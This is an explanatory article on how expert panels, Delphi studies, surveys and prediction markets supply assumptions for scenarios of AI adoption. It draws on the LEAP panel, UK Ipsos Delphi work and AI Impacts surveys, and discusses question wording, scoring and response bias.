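# Expert panels as a source of assumptions about the transition to AI

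## What expert panels supply to scenarios of AI adoption

An expert panel is a group of people who know a subject and answer the same questions about it, usually in numbers, so that their answers can be combined. Researchers call the formal version expert elicitation, which follows a set procedure for obtaining estimates and their uncertainty. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, in which anonymous panelists answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before they revise their own. Governments, companies and medical bodies use such panels when measurements are missing or would come too late. This is the case for the transition to AI, the period in which AI systems do a growing part of the work while people still do or supervise the rest. Anyone who plans for those years needs figures that no dataset yet contains.

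Suppose a labor department planner wants to know how many workers will need training in AI tools. The planner needs, among other figures, the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The measured share rose from 4.1% in late 2024, when measurements began, to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists to forecast the 2030 share, and the median answer was 18%.

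The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized that panel, also set resolution criteria in advance for judging which forecasts were right. It will take the 2030 figure from a later edition of the same St. Louis survey. If there is none, it will use a comparable national survey, and if there is no such survey either, it will ask the panel to estimate the current value. Where a survey gives a range, it will use the midpoint.

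### What a scenario takes as given

A scenario assumption is a value or range that a scenario takes as given. It commits its user to less than a prediction, which can turn out to be wrong. A planner who assumes 18% for 2030 is working out what would follow if that were true, and can also run scenarios at 9% and 30% without contradiction. The planner still needs some justification for the values, since a training budget based on 90% would probably waste money. The spread of an expert panel's answers helps the planner decide how far apart to set the scenarios, and the panelists' written reasons describe what would have to happen for the high or low value to come true.

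Two of the quantities that describe a transition period are the hours of work that AI assists and the share of work that people hand over to AI entirely. They can move in opposite directions. One panelist in the study by Murphy and colleagues imagined a legal brief that used to take five hours and now takes thirty minutes with AI, and wondered whether to count five hours or thirty minutes as assisted work. If a firm stops employing people for a task, that task contributes no assisted hours. Some panelists therefore thought that the measured share of assisted hours could flatten or fall while AI's effect on work kept growing.

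A scenario also needs an assumption about how much time people spend checking AI output. If checking an AI draft takes as long as writing one used to, the AI saves no time. The St. Louis survey measures checking time poorly, because respondents report the time they spend actively using the tool, and someone who prints out a draft and corrects it by hand may not count that time.

Expert panels also supply assumptions about how quickly AI use spreads from sector to sector. In the last quarter of 2024, AI assisted 9.2% of work hours in computer and mathematical occupations and 4.7% in business and financial occupations, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, a set of data series on the St. Louis Fed's FRED site. The national average of 4.1% would mislead a planner responsible for either group.

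### Capability, adoption and impact

Capability forecasts estimate what AI can do, adoption forecasts estimate how much people use it, and impact forecasts estimate what results from that use. Scenarios go wrong when they use a number from one kind of forecast as if it came from another.

The gaps between AI's capability, adoption and impact are large. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that generative AI could perform around half of the work, on average, in occupations between roughly the 80th and 90th percentiles of the wage distribution. In a mid-2026 survey, adoption across the whole workforce was 6.3% of work hours. Workers in that survey reported that AI had saved them time equal to 2.2% of all work hours, or about one hour for every three assisted.

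A planner cannot predict adoption by applying a fixed discount to capability. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) compares the share of workers who use AI in each occupation with the share predicted by "exposure" scores, which rate how much of a job AI could do. Some of the scores explain about half of the variation between occupations, but predictions for individual occupations can be far off. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, against a prediction of 61%, while 75.7% of computer and office machine repairers use it, about double what common scores predict. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors seem to limit use among the secretaries. The repairers do manual work, but they also have to look up a lot of information. People who know these workplaces may be able to supply such details, which capability scores cannot.

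### Why not extend the trend, or ask one good expert?

Extending the trend takes little work and is worth doing as a check, but a short series is consistent with very different futures. The share rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in about a year and a half. If it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points a year, it will reach about 13% at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach about 23%. There is not yet enough data to tell which description is better. Neither calculation allows for a ceiling, which many of the more cautious panelists expect because a large part of the workforce does manual or face-to-face work.

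The measurements are also less precise than figures with decimal places usually are. Respondents choose ranges, such as "15 minutes to 1 hour" a day, so their answers give only a lower and an upper bound on assisted hours, and FRED publishes the midpoint. For November 2024 the bounds were 1.6% and 6.6%. The total rise since then is smaller than the gap between those bounds, but the ranges have probably biased each quarter in much the same way, which would make the direction of the trend more reliable than its level. Estimates for individual occupations are even less precise. In the life, physical and social sciences the share went from 6.1% to 12.7% in a single quarter and then back to 10.1%, so a trend line through those points would mostly reflect who happened to answer.

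Other sources disagree even on whether AI use is rising or falling, so a planner's projection can depend on which survey they choose. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, last updated in November 2026, compares three US surveys of AI use at work, of which two show continued growth and one shows a decline. It also reports that firms in most of the seven countries covered, led by US, British and German firms, expect their use of generative AI to fall. These surveys count the people or firms that use AI at all, so their figures could fall even while the remaining users spend more hours using it.

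Unlike a trend line, a single expert can take ceilings and workplace rules into account, but the estimate depends on which expert is asked. A quarter of the panelists gave 9% or less as their central estimate for 2030, and another quarter gave 30% or more. A planner who consulted one panelist at random would have about an even chance of getting an estimate from one of these two outer groups, and would have no way of knowing it. Choosing by profession would not help much, because Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely statistically significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists across their questions.

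Asking many people helps because their errors can partly offset each other. If one panelist overestimates how fast offices reorganize and another overestimates how many jobs are out of AI's reach, the two mistakes pull the group's central estimate in opposite directions. Errors offset each other only to the extent that they are independent. If all the panelists have read the same report, they share its errors, and adding more panelists who have read it does not remove them.

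### The Delphi method

The Delphi method is an attempt to collect many judgments while preserving some of their independence. It dates from the early Cold War, when the US military wanted to know how new technology would change warfare. Theory, formal models and trend extrapolation all gave poor guidance in fields without established laws. At RAND, a research organization that worked for the US Air Force, Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Nicholas Rescher developed a procedure for questioning experts instead. Early panelists estimated the probability, frequency and intensity of possible enemy attacks, received anonymous comments from other experts, and answered again. The name refers to the Greek oracle, and the developers disliked it because it suggested the occult. By 1964 RAND researchers were using the method for long-range civilian forecasts, including forecasts of automation.

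Four features define it:

- **Anonymity.** Panelists do not know who gave which answer, so a famous professor's 40% carries no more weight than anyone else's.
- **Rounds.** Everyone answers at least twice and may change an answer without losing face.
- **Controlled feedback.** Between rounds a facilitator, the person who runs the panel, passes on a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and leaves out what is irrelevant.
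- **Statistical summary.** The result is a set of figures for the whole group, including the spread, so nobody has to negotiate a joint statement.

In the work-hours case, a panelist might write 12%, on the grounds that plumbers and bartenders have little use for a chatbot. The facilitator reports back that the median answer was 18% and that several people with high estimates pointed to AI features now built into email and office software. The panelist had not considered that and moves to 15%. Another panelist, also at 12%, had already considered it and keeps the same estimate. The facilitator stops when the answers have stabilized or after a preset number of rounds. Agreement at that point is not evidence that the estimate is correct, so many practitioners no longer aim for consensus and report lasting disagreement as a finding.

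The 18% came from a single survey that panelists answered privately, not from a Delphi in the strict sense. Panelists can compare their answers with the group's once the organizers publish results, and the organizers plan to repeat earlier questions from the second year on. Feedback and revision therefore still occur, but much more slowly than in a Delphi.

Delphi competes with simpler ways of asking.

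| Format | How the number comes about | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Private estimates, summary of the group, revised estimates | Panelists can learn from each other's reasons without knowing who gave them | Slow; panelists may drift towards the middle |
| One-off survey | Each person answers once, alone | Reaches many people; answers stay independent | No exchange of reasons; dates quickly |
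| Face-to-face meeting | The group talks until it settles on an answer | Fast; clears up misunderstandings on the spot | Senior or forceful people can steer the result |
| Prediction market | Traders buy and sell shares in outcomes; prices serve as probabilities | Updates continuously; rewards accuracy | Needs many active traders and a clear payout rule |

The largest surveys in the field are one-off. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey had more respondents than a Delphi facilitator could handle, but it left out the economists and managers who may know more about adoption, and the respondents' payment did not depend on accuracy.

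Manifold also has a prediction market on the work-hours question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* The traders' median was between 20% and 25%, a little above the panel's answer, and they put about a one-in-five chance on a share above 50%. Very few people had traded, so these prices are closer to the opinions of a few enthusiasts than to a broad market forecast.

### Reading a panel's numbers

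Suppose seven panelists give these central estimates for 2030, in percent of work hours: 5, 9, 12, 18, 25, 30 and 45. The median, or middle value, is 18. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the panel, from the value a quarter of the way up the list (9) to the value three quarters of the way up (30). The mean is about 21, higher than the median because the 45 pulls it up. If the highest estimate had been 90 instead of 45, the mean would have risen to 27 but the median would not have changed, which is one reason panel organizers like medians.

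A central estimate does not indicate how confident the forecaster is, so many organizers also collect quantile forecasts. A quantile is a value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a stated probability of falling below. A panelist who gives a 25% quantile of 9% and a 75% quantile of 28% thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the share ends up below 9% and a one-in-four chance that it ends up above 28%.

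The seven numbers are invented, but their median and interquartile range match those of the real panel, and 9 and 28 were the real panel's median answers for the two outer quantiles. The range "9 to 30" measures disagreement between panelists, whereas "9 to 28" measures a typical panelist's own uncertainty about the answer. A planner who wants a range for the outcome needs both kinds of uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues combine them by averaging all the panelists' probability distributions. The middle half of this pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, which is wider than either of the other ranges, so a scenario writer who copies "9 to 30" from a summary will understate the uncertainty.

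### From the question to the assumption

Between the planner's need and the number in the scenario lie several steps, and something different can bend the number at each.

1. The organizer writes the question. Loose wording is the danger, since panelists who understand "assisted" differently are estimating different things. In the survey that produced the 18%, a question about AI in school lessons went so badly wrong in this way that the researchers dropped it from their analysis.
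2. The organizer picks and invites the panel. Those who accept may hold other views than those who decline.
3. Panelists read the background material. Any number in it can act as an anchor, pulling later estimates towards itself. The material for the work-hours question gave a baseline, or starting value, of 2%, which came from an early version of the St. Louis study; the later version implies 4.1%.
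4. Panelists see the group's answers. Some then move because they have learned something, and others out of conformity, simply because the group is elsewhere.
5. In some procedures, such as the IDEA protocol, panelists also discuss the question between two private estimates. Confident speakers can carry the others with them whether or not they are right.
6. The analyst combines the estimates. The choice between mean, median and pooled distribution changes the result, and a single figure hides the disagreement behind it.
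7. The planner writes the result into a scenario next to answers to other questions. Each may be reasonable alone and yet clash with the rest, as when 18% of hours assisted stands beside an employment figure that presupposes far heavier use of AI.

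## Writing questions that experts can answer

To get a usable number from a panel, an organizer has to specify a quantity, a date, a data source and resolution criteria before anyone answers. The question on assisted work hours has all four. Most expectations about AI start out less specific. For example, two experts can agree that "people will understand AI much better in ten years" while imagining quite different futures.

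### Rewriting a hypothesis

A Delphi study for the UK government collected several expectations of this kind. Beginning in February 2024, the research company Ipsos interviewed 22 AI specialists from technology companies, universities, unions, banks and other organizations, for an hour each. Ipsos drew a list of issues and hypotheses from the interviews and surveyed the specialists online in April and May. Eighteen of them rated how urgently each issue needed policy intervention and how likely each development was in the next ten years. The government published the results in January 2026 as *AI Skills for Life and Work: Delphi Study* (Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth, 2026). Unlike panelists in RAND's original procedure, the specialists filled in only one survey, so they could not revise their ratings after seeing the group's.

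Ipsos wanted to know which issues deserved further research, and ratings are good enough for that, but they are of little use to a planner who needs a number for 2034. For example, most of the specialists thought it likely that AI literacy among the UK public would be significantly higher in ten years. Clemence and colleagues define AI literacy to include evaluating AI critically, working with it effectively and using it as a tool, and people could get better at one of those while getting worse at another. "Significantly higher" could mean a rise of five percentage points or fifty. One specialist may tick "likely" at a probability of 60% and another only at 90%.

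A version that a panel could answer, and that someone could later check, might read:

> What percentage of UK adults surveyed in the first quarter of 2034 will say they can explain in detail what AI is?

Ipsos also surveyed the public for the same project, so a data source already exists. *AI Skills for Life and Work: Drivers analysis* (Wickett-Whyte, Tulasiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17% of a random sample of 1,189 adults could explain in detail what AI is in early March 2024. If Ipsos repeats the survey with the same wording and sampling, the new figure settles the question. If not, the organizer uses whichever random-sample survey within a year of the target date has the closest wording, or cancels the question if there is none. The percentage is of all adults, including those who have never heard of AI (34 people in the 2024 sample).

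Panelists would give a median and two outer quantiles, so nobody would have to interpret "likely" or "significantly". A planner who regards a doubling from 17% as significant can use the quantiles to estimate the probability the panel gives to a figure above 34%. With a sample of this size, chance can move the result by about two points in either direction, so the organizer should not treat a rise from 17% to 19% as a real change.

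The new question is narrower than the hypothesis. It measures what people believe about their own knowledge, and what they count as "in detail" may change as AI becomes more familiar. It also doesn't capture the view of some of the specialists that easier tools require less understanding, so literacy might not rise at all. The organizer could capture that view by also asking about the use of generative AI chatbots, which 35% of the 2024 sample reported. A panelist who expects easy tools and shallow understanding could then write 85% for use and 17% for explanation, where the original survey only allowed them to tick "unlikely".

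Other hypotheses are harder to tie to a dataset. For example, the specialists disagreed about whether technical skills would become less relevant at work than non-technical ones. Job advertisements are a possible source, and the Ipsos project analyzed UK advertisements from 2021 to 2023. However, advertisements cover only new hires, and their wording goes out of date quickly. One specialist said that prompt engineering had appeared about 18 months earlier and was already fading as a job. A question about the number of advertisements for prompt engineers in 2034 could resolve near zero even if half the workforce wrote prompts regularly.

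### When the panel itself supplies the answer

Because no dataset records "the general level of AI progress", the Forecasting Research Institute decided that its own panel would later judge the outcome of forecasts about it, a method that researchers call intersubjective resolution. In the panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. They estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. On average, panelists estimated 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

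Murphy and colleagues at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that this treated a share of votes as a probability. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate has a 90% chance of winning the election.

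The blogger titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, worked out how far a panelist's answer could lie from the panelist's belief (LEAP is the panel's abbreviation). Take a panelist who believes that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and who also thinks that the panel could misjudge it. If progress is rapid, this panelist gives a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. If progress is slower, the panelist still gives that a 20% chance. The probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then:

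0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 0.36

So someone who believes 23% should answer 36%. The extra points come from the slower futures. They are more than three times as probable as the rapid one, so even occasional misjudgments there add up. If the panel is 10% likely to err in either direction, the answer is 28%. The same formula also runs backwards, from the published 23% to the belief behind it:

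| Belief in rapid progress | Chance the panel picks "rapid" if progress is rapid | Chance the panel picks "rapid" if it is not | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 23% | 90% | 10% | 28% |
| 23% | 90% | 20% | 36% |
| 16% | 90% | 10% | 23% |
| 4% | 90% | 20% | 23% |

This still simplifies the question, because the panelists had to estimate a share of votes, and the best estimate depends on how the organizers score it. Suppose 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% would choose it after slower progress. Under squared-error scoring, which the Institute uses, the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the two shares, which is again 36%. Under absolute-error scoring it is 20%, because the slower futures are more likely and moving the estimate towards 90% would increase the expected error. In a similar example by titotal, with a panel of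 57 people, the best answers are 35% and 20%.

Hardly anyone would do such calculations in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of them scenario description, and titotal suspects that many panelists simply gave their own probability of rapid progress. David Mathers, a superforecaster (someone with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments), said in a comment that he had. If most panelists did the same, the original headline was roughly right by accident, but if most answered the question as written, their belief in rapid progress may have been far below 23%. Nobody can tell from the answers which they did, so a planner should neither use the 23% as a probability nor try to correct it with the formula.

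The research team asked indirectly because they wanted to measure the panel's accuracy. People in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question would have no agreed answer to score against. Ezra Karger, one of the team, also gave the example of a stubborn panelist called Bob who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's forecast of what his peers will say is still informative, and researchers can reward him for getting it right. In reply, titotal accepted the case for questions that can be scored, but doubted that a single question could separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. A person who answers 50% may think rapid progress has an even chance of happening and that the panel will judge it correctly, or may think that the panelists answer at random. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal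 agreed.

The method can work when nearly all experts will agree on what happened, as an example of Bouchard's shows. Suppose researchers ask what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Practically all of them will say so or practically none will, and they will be right. A forecaster who gives an eruption a 51% chance and understands squared-error scoring should therefore give that same 51% as the answer. Bouchard found even this version confusing, since nobody expects 51% of volcanologists to report an eruption. Questions about AI progress can't rely on such agreement. According to a member of the research team, some people held that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, while Bouchard put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 below 1 in 1,000.

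In early December 2025 the team reworded the report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. By then the earlier reading of the figure as a probability had spread. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* had presented it as the experts' odds on the technology leaders' timeline, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in a blog summary that December, also wrote of a 23% chance.

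As a remedy, titotal proposed asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario, then for the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of the panel that would agree with them if progress turned out to be rapid. Researchers can score answers to the questions about the panel, and the direct question shows what panelists believe. The Institute partly addressed the problem in its survey of April and May 2026, which asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert's answer was 80% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and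 Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). That figure is a probability, and the definition leaves future panelists less room to disagree than "best matching" did, but the question still mixes a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel.

### How slow is "slow"?

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and makes songs that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help. Panelists had no option with less progress. Bouchard thought such a high starting point would pull their answers upwards, and would have preferred the lowest scenario to be one in which progress stalls or stays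 modest.

Bouchard argued that even the slow scenario was ambitious, citing Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users tend to expect fast progress. Their median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, although Metaculus's criteria are stricter than the scenario's. The software part of the scenario soon looked less ambitious. In May 2026 the research organization METR measured an Anthropic model at 80% success on software tasks that take people just over three hours. The slow scenario requires success on only about half of the eight-hour jobs, four and a half years later.

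The report author who replied to Bouchard pointed out that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario, and trusted the panelists to understand this. The author also quoted the instructions, which told panelists that people might disagree about what counts as slow or rapid progress and asked them to choose the scenario that best represented their views overall. The author agreed that the report should have included the "best matching" qualifier with the results. Adding scenarios would have made a long question longer and might have made the answers worse, and other questions in the survey covered a wider range of outcomes. These are reasonable defenses of a compromise, but they do not settle whether the scenarios pulled the answers upwards, because a panelist can understand "best matching" and still take the middle description as the normal case. As Bouchard noted, measuring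 the effect would take at least two versions of the question. The organizer could give half the panel a set of scenarios that begins with "little change since 2025" and compare the answers.

### What happens when researchers vary the wording

The largest recorded effect of question wording in this field concerns human extinction. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Bouchard cites, respondents estimated the probability that humans would go extinct by 2100. When they had to answer with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they had to complete the phrase "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, smaller by a factor of 750,000.

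The format and the examples changed together, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. The report author who replied to Bouchard attributed the result to the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities, which is probably most of the explanation. On a percentage scale, 1% looks like the bottom, and few people think of writing 0.00001%. Rewording the event seems to matter much less. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, asked them about extinction in four wordings. According to its *FAQ* on its methods, the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The problem with low probabilities matters little to a planner who asks about shares between 5% and 50%, but it becomes serious when a scenario needs the probability of a rare shock, such as a month-long national outage of AI services.

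Changing one noun in a question can move a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned respondents to one of two questions. One asked when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of automating all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. In the 2022 survey, the corresponding years were 2060 and 2164. The occupation question also drew distant dates in the first survey, in 2016, when the median respondent put the 50% point 100 years away (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

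Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. The gap is also hard to justify logically, because an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the occupation date should be no later than the task date. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, meant "task" very broadly, so that it would include a whole occupation. Respondents may have pictured smaller tasks, like writing an email or folding a shirt, and forgotten the work of combining them.

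Neither 2047 nor 2116 is obviously the right year to quote. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both sets of answers, using a different statistical method, and arrives at a 50% chance by 2073. It also finds that the 2047 result, which came from the question about tasks, has had far more coverage, so a reader who has heard that researchers expect human-level AI around 2047 has probably never heard of 2116. The 2047 figure is itself an average across two wordings of the question. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half for the probability in 10, 20 and 40 years.

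AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle about researchers expecting advanced AI "sooner than we thought". Anyone who takes a date from it should check whether the date refers to tasks or occupations before comparing it with 2047. The answers were also 21 months old on publication, a long time in this field.

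An organizer can easily add a similar check to the work-hours question. Half the panel could forecast the percentage of work hours that generative AI will assist, and the other half could forecast the number of assisted hours in a 40-hour week. The existing median of 18% corresponds to 7.2 hours. If the second group's median were 3 hours or 12, the planner would know that the 18% depended largely on how the question was phrased.

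### Capability questions and adoption questions

The instructions for the three scenarios were to consider capabilities and disregard adoption, since regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI out of work that it can do. AI Impacts gave its respondents a similar instruction: "Think feasibility, not adoption." A panelist who followed these instructions left out adoption, which a planner needs to consider when estimating hours of use. This omission is easy to forget once the answer is a single number in a spreadsheet.

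Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on text-based work tasks. In the second quarter of 2024, AI models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people around an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the rate was above 70%. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. These figures need not conflict with the panel's 18% for the same year, because the two percentages measure different things. Mertens and colleagues estimate how often the output is at least minimally good enough when someone gives a model a suitable text task. The panel's figure is the share of all work hours, including those of roofers and nurses, in which somebody uses generative AI.

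Whether AI takes over a task it can do depends on employers and workers. They have to judge whether the tool is worth its price, check that the rules allow it, and decide how much of the task to hand over. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models when automating part of a task is more attractive than automating all of it. Its accuracy data come from asking people familiar with particular occupations how accurate a computer vision system would have to be at each task. Two tasks that look equally easy for AI can have very different accuracy requirements, and a firm may keep a person on the more demanding one for years.

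A forecast of AI capability also does not set an upper limit on adoption. The AI Impacts questions concern machines that work unaided, while the St. Louis survey counts an hour as assisted if a worker uses generative AI during it, even for a rough draft that the worker mostly rewrites. AI can therefore assist with many hours of work that it could not do alone.

A planner who needs an estimate of AI-assisted working hours should therefore ask for it directly, and ask any question about capabilities separately. The two answers are more useful together than either is alone. One panelist may expect rapid progress in capabilities but only 12% of hours to be assisted, because whole tasks will disappear from people's working days. Another may give the same 12% because they expect slow progress. In the first case, the planner would prepare for people changing jobs, and in the second, for a modest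 amount of training in existing jobs.

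## Who sits on the panel: experts, forecasters and language models

Different groups can give very different answers to the same question. When Murphy and colleagues asked what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030, the median answer was 18% among experts and 10% among members of the public. An organizer's choice of whom to invite therefore influences the assumption that the panel produces.

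### Building the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute sought the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI, and it drew up lists for four groups. The computer scientists were highly cited AI authors of various ages and researchers with top-rated papers at two leading conferences. The economists were highly cited authors on technology and growth and members of a standing panel of prominent US economists. The industry list included contributors to leading AI models and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For the policy group, the Institute usually picked five researchers at random from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programs. It also invited everyone on *Time* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI, and 12 of them took part.

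Invitees could recommend other people, which led to 172 more invitations. They were asked on the form to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This was a sensible precaution, since recommendations tend to bring in friends with similar views.

339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees and 68 economists. The Institute put the same questions to 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public sample had already completed forecasting projects lasting several weeks, so they were probably more patient than the average person.

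Experts receive $2,000 for a year of twelve surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. The median superforecaster nevertheless spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert and 29 minutes for the median member of the public.

The Institute also offers prizes for accuracy, with scoring rules that reward honest answers. Suppose a panelist gives 9% as the 25% quantile for assisted work hours. The panelist loses one point if the true share turns out to be 13% and three points if it turns out to be 5%, although both are four percentage points from the forecast. With penalties in that ratio, panelists minimize their expected loss by stating their true 25% quantile. Giving a few large prizes to the top scorers may weaken this incentive, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, because someone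 who wants to finish first can have reason to give an extreme forecast. Prizes for the 2030 question also can't be awarded until there is a figure for 2030.

### Who accepted the invitation

Only a small share of the people on the Institute's lists took part.

| Group | People listed | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy specialists | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
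| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |

These counts group people by the list on which the Institute first found them, so they differ from the final group sizes. They add up to 280 instead of 339, presumably because they leave out people who joined on a recommendation.

A low response rate biases a panel's results if people's willingness to answer is related to their views about AI. Otherwise, even a random 7% of the lists would make a panel large enough for most purposes. Murphy and colleagues could compare those who answered with those who didn't only on characteristics they could look up for everyone on their original lists.

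| Characteristic | Invited | Answered | Answered, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a leading AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Men | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources where they do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a serious danger. The Institute defined ties to the movement broadly, to include working on AI safety or for an employer the movement had funded. Going by the table, people with such ties were about 2.4 times as likely to answer as other invitees. This may be because many of them already knew the Institute, whose funders for this project include Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement.

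Staff of leading AI labs were only about 40% as likely to answer as other invitees, perhaps because they were too busy or worried about what their employer would think. Some panelists also skip questions on which they have inside information. This is proper, but the panel can lose its best-informed members on those questions.

The panel also changes as people drop out. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and the second, and by 4% between the second and the third. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth survey, which covered catastrophes and cybercrime. Anyone comparing forecasts from different years should check that the same people made them.

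### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Pollsters correct for uneven response by giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups. Suppose 100 panelists answer the work-hours question. The 28 with ties to effective altruism give an average of 30%, and the other 72 give an average of 15%. The plain average is:

0.28 × 30 + 0.72 × 15 = 19.2

Only 14% of the people invited had such ties. The analyst therefore gives each of the 28 a weight of 14/28 = 0.5 and each of the others a weight of 86/72 ≈ 1.19. The two groups now count in the same proportions as on the invitation list:

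0.14 × 30 + 0.86 × 15 = 17.1

The correction of 2.1 points is the error in the group's share (14 percentage points) times the difference between the groups' averages (15 points). A planner can quickly check any panel with the same calculation. If the groups' averages are close, even a lopsided panel gives nearly the right overall average.

The Institute weights its experts on eight characteristics. These form too many combinations to weight separately, since the panel may contain, for example, only one or two older female economists from Asia. The Institute instead uses raking, which adjusts the weights until the panel matches the target on one characteristic, does the same for each of the others, and repeats the cycle until the panel roughly matches on all eight. To find a median, the analyst sorts the answers and adds up their weights in order, taking the answer at which the sum reaches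 half of the total weight.

Reweighting barely changed the results. At least half of the expert forecasts in each survey moved by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the largest change was 0.38 standard deviations. The most likely explanation is that respondents with and without ties to effective altruism gave similar forecasts, and that lab staff's forecasts were similar to those of other respondents. Corrections for different characteristics may also have canceled each other out.

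This is reassuring only about the characteristics in the table. Reweighting assumes that the lab staff who answered think like the lab staff who didn't. Suppose that the invited lab staff expect 40% of hours to be assisted on average, but those who answer the survey expect 25%, and everyone else expects 16%. The average for all invitees would be 20.3%. The plain average of the answers is 16.7%, and weighting the lab staff to their 18% share of invitees raises it to 17.6%. That closes only a quarter of the gap, because the weighted average still uses 25% for lab staff instead of 40%. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened. An organizer could get a hint by asking people who decline the invitation to answer one question.

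Weighting also can't make up for leaving people off the lists. "Industry" here means companies that develop or sell AI. The Institute had no list of hospital managers, insurance executives or union officials, although such people may know more than a famous computer scientist about whether an office will let its staff use a chatbot.

An organizer who needs an adoption figure could add a fifth list, of people who buy AI tools for ordinary firms or manage their use.

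### How far the groups differ

The panel shows little sign that economists expect less AI progress than other professions, or that AI company staff expect more, though both groups have that reputation. Murphy and colleagues compared pairs of professions 408 times and found 32 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. With 68 to 119 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, but they would have found a large and consistent one.

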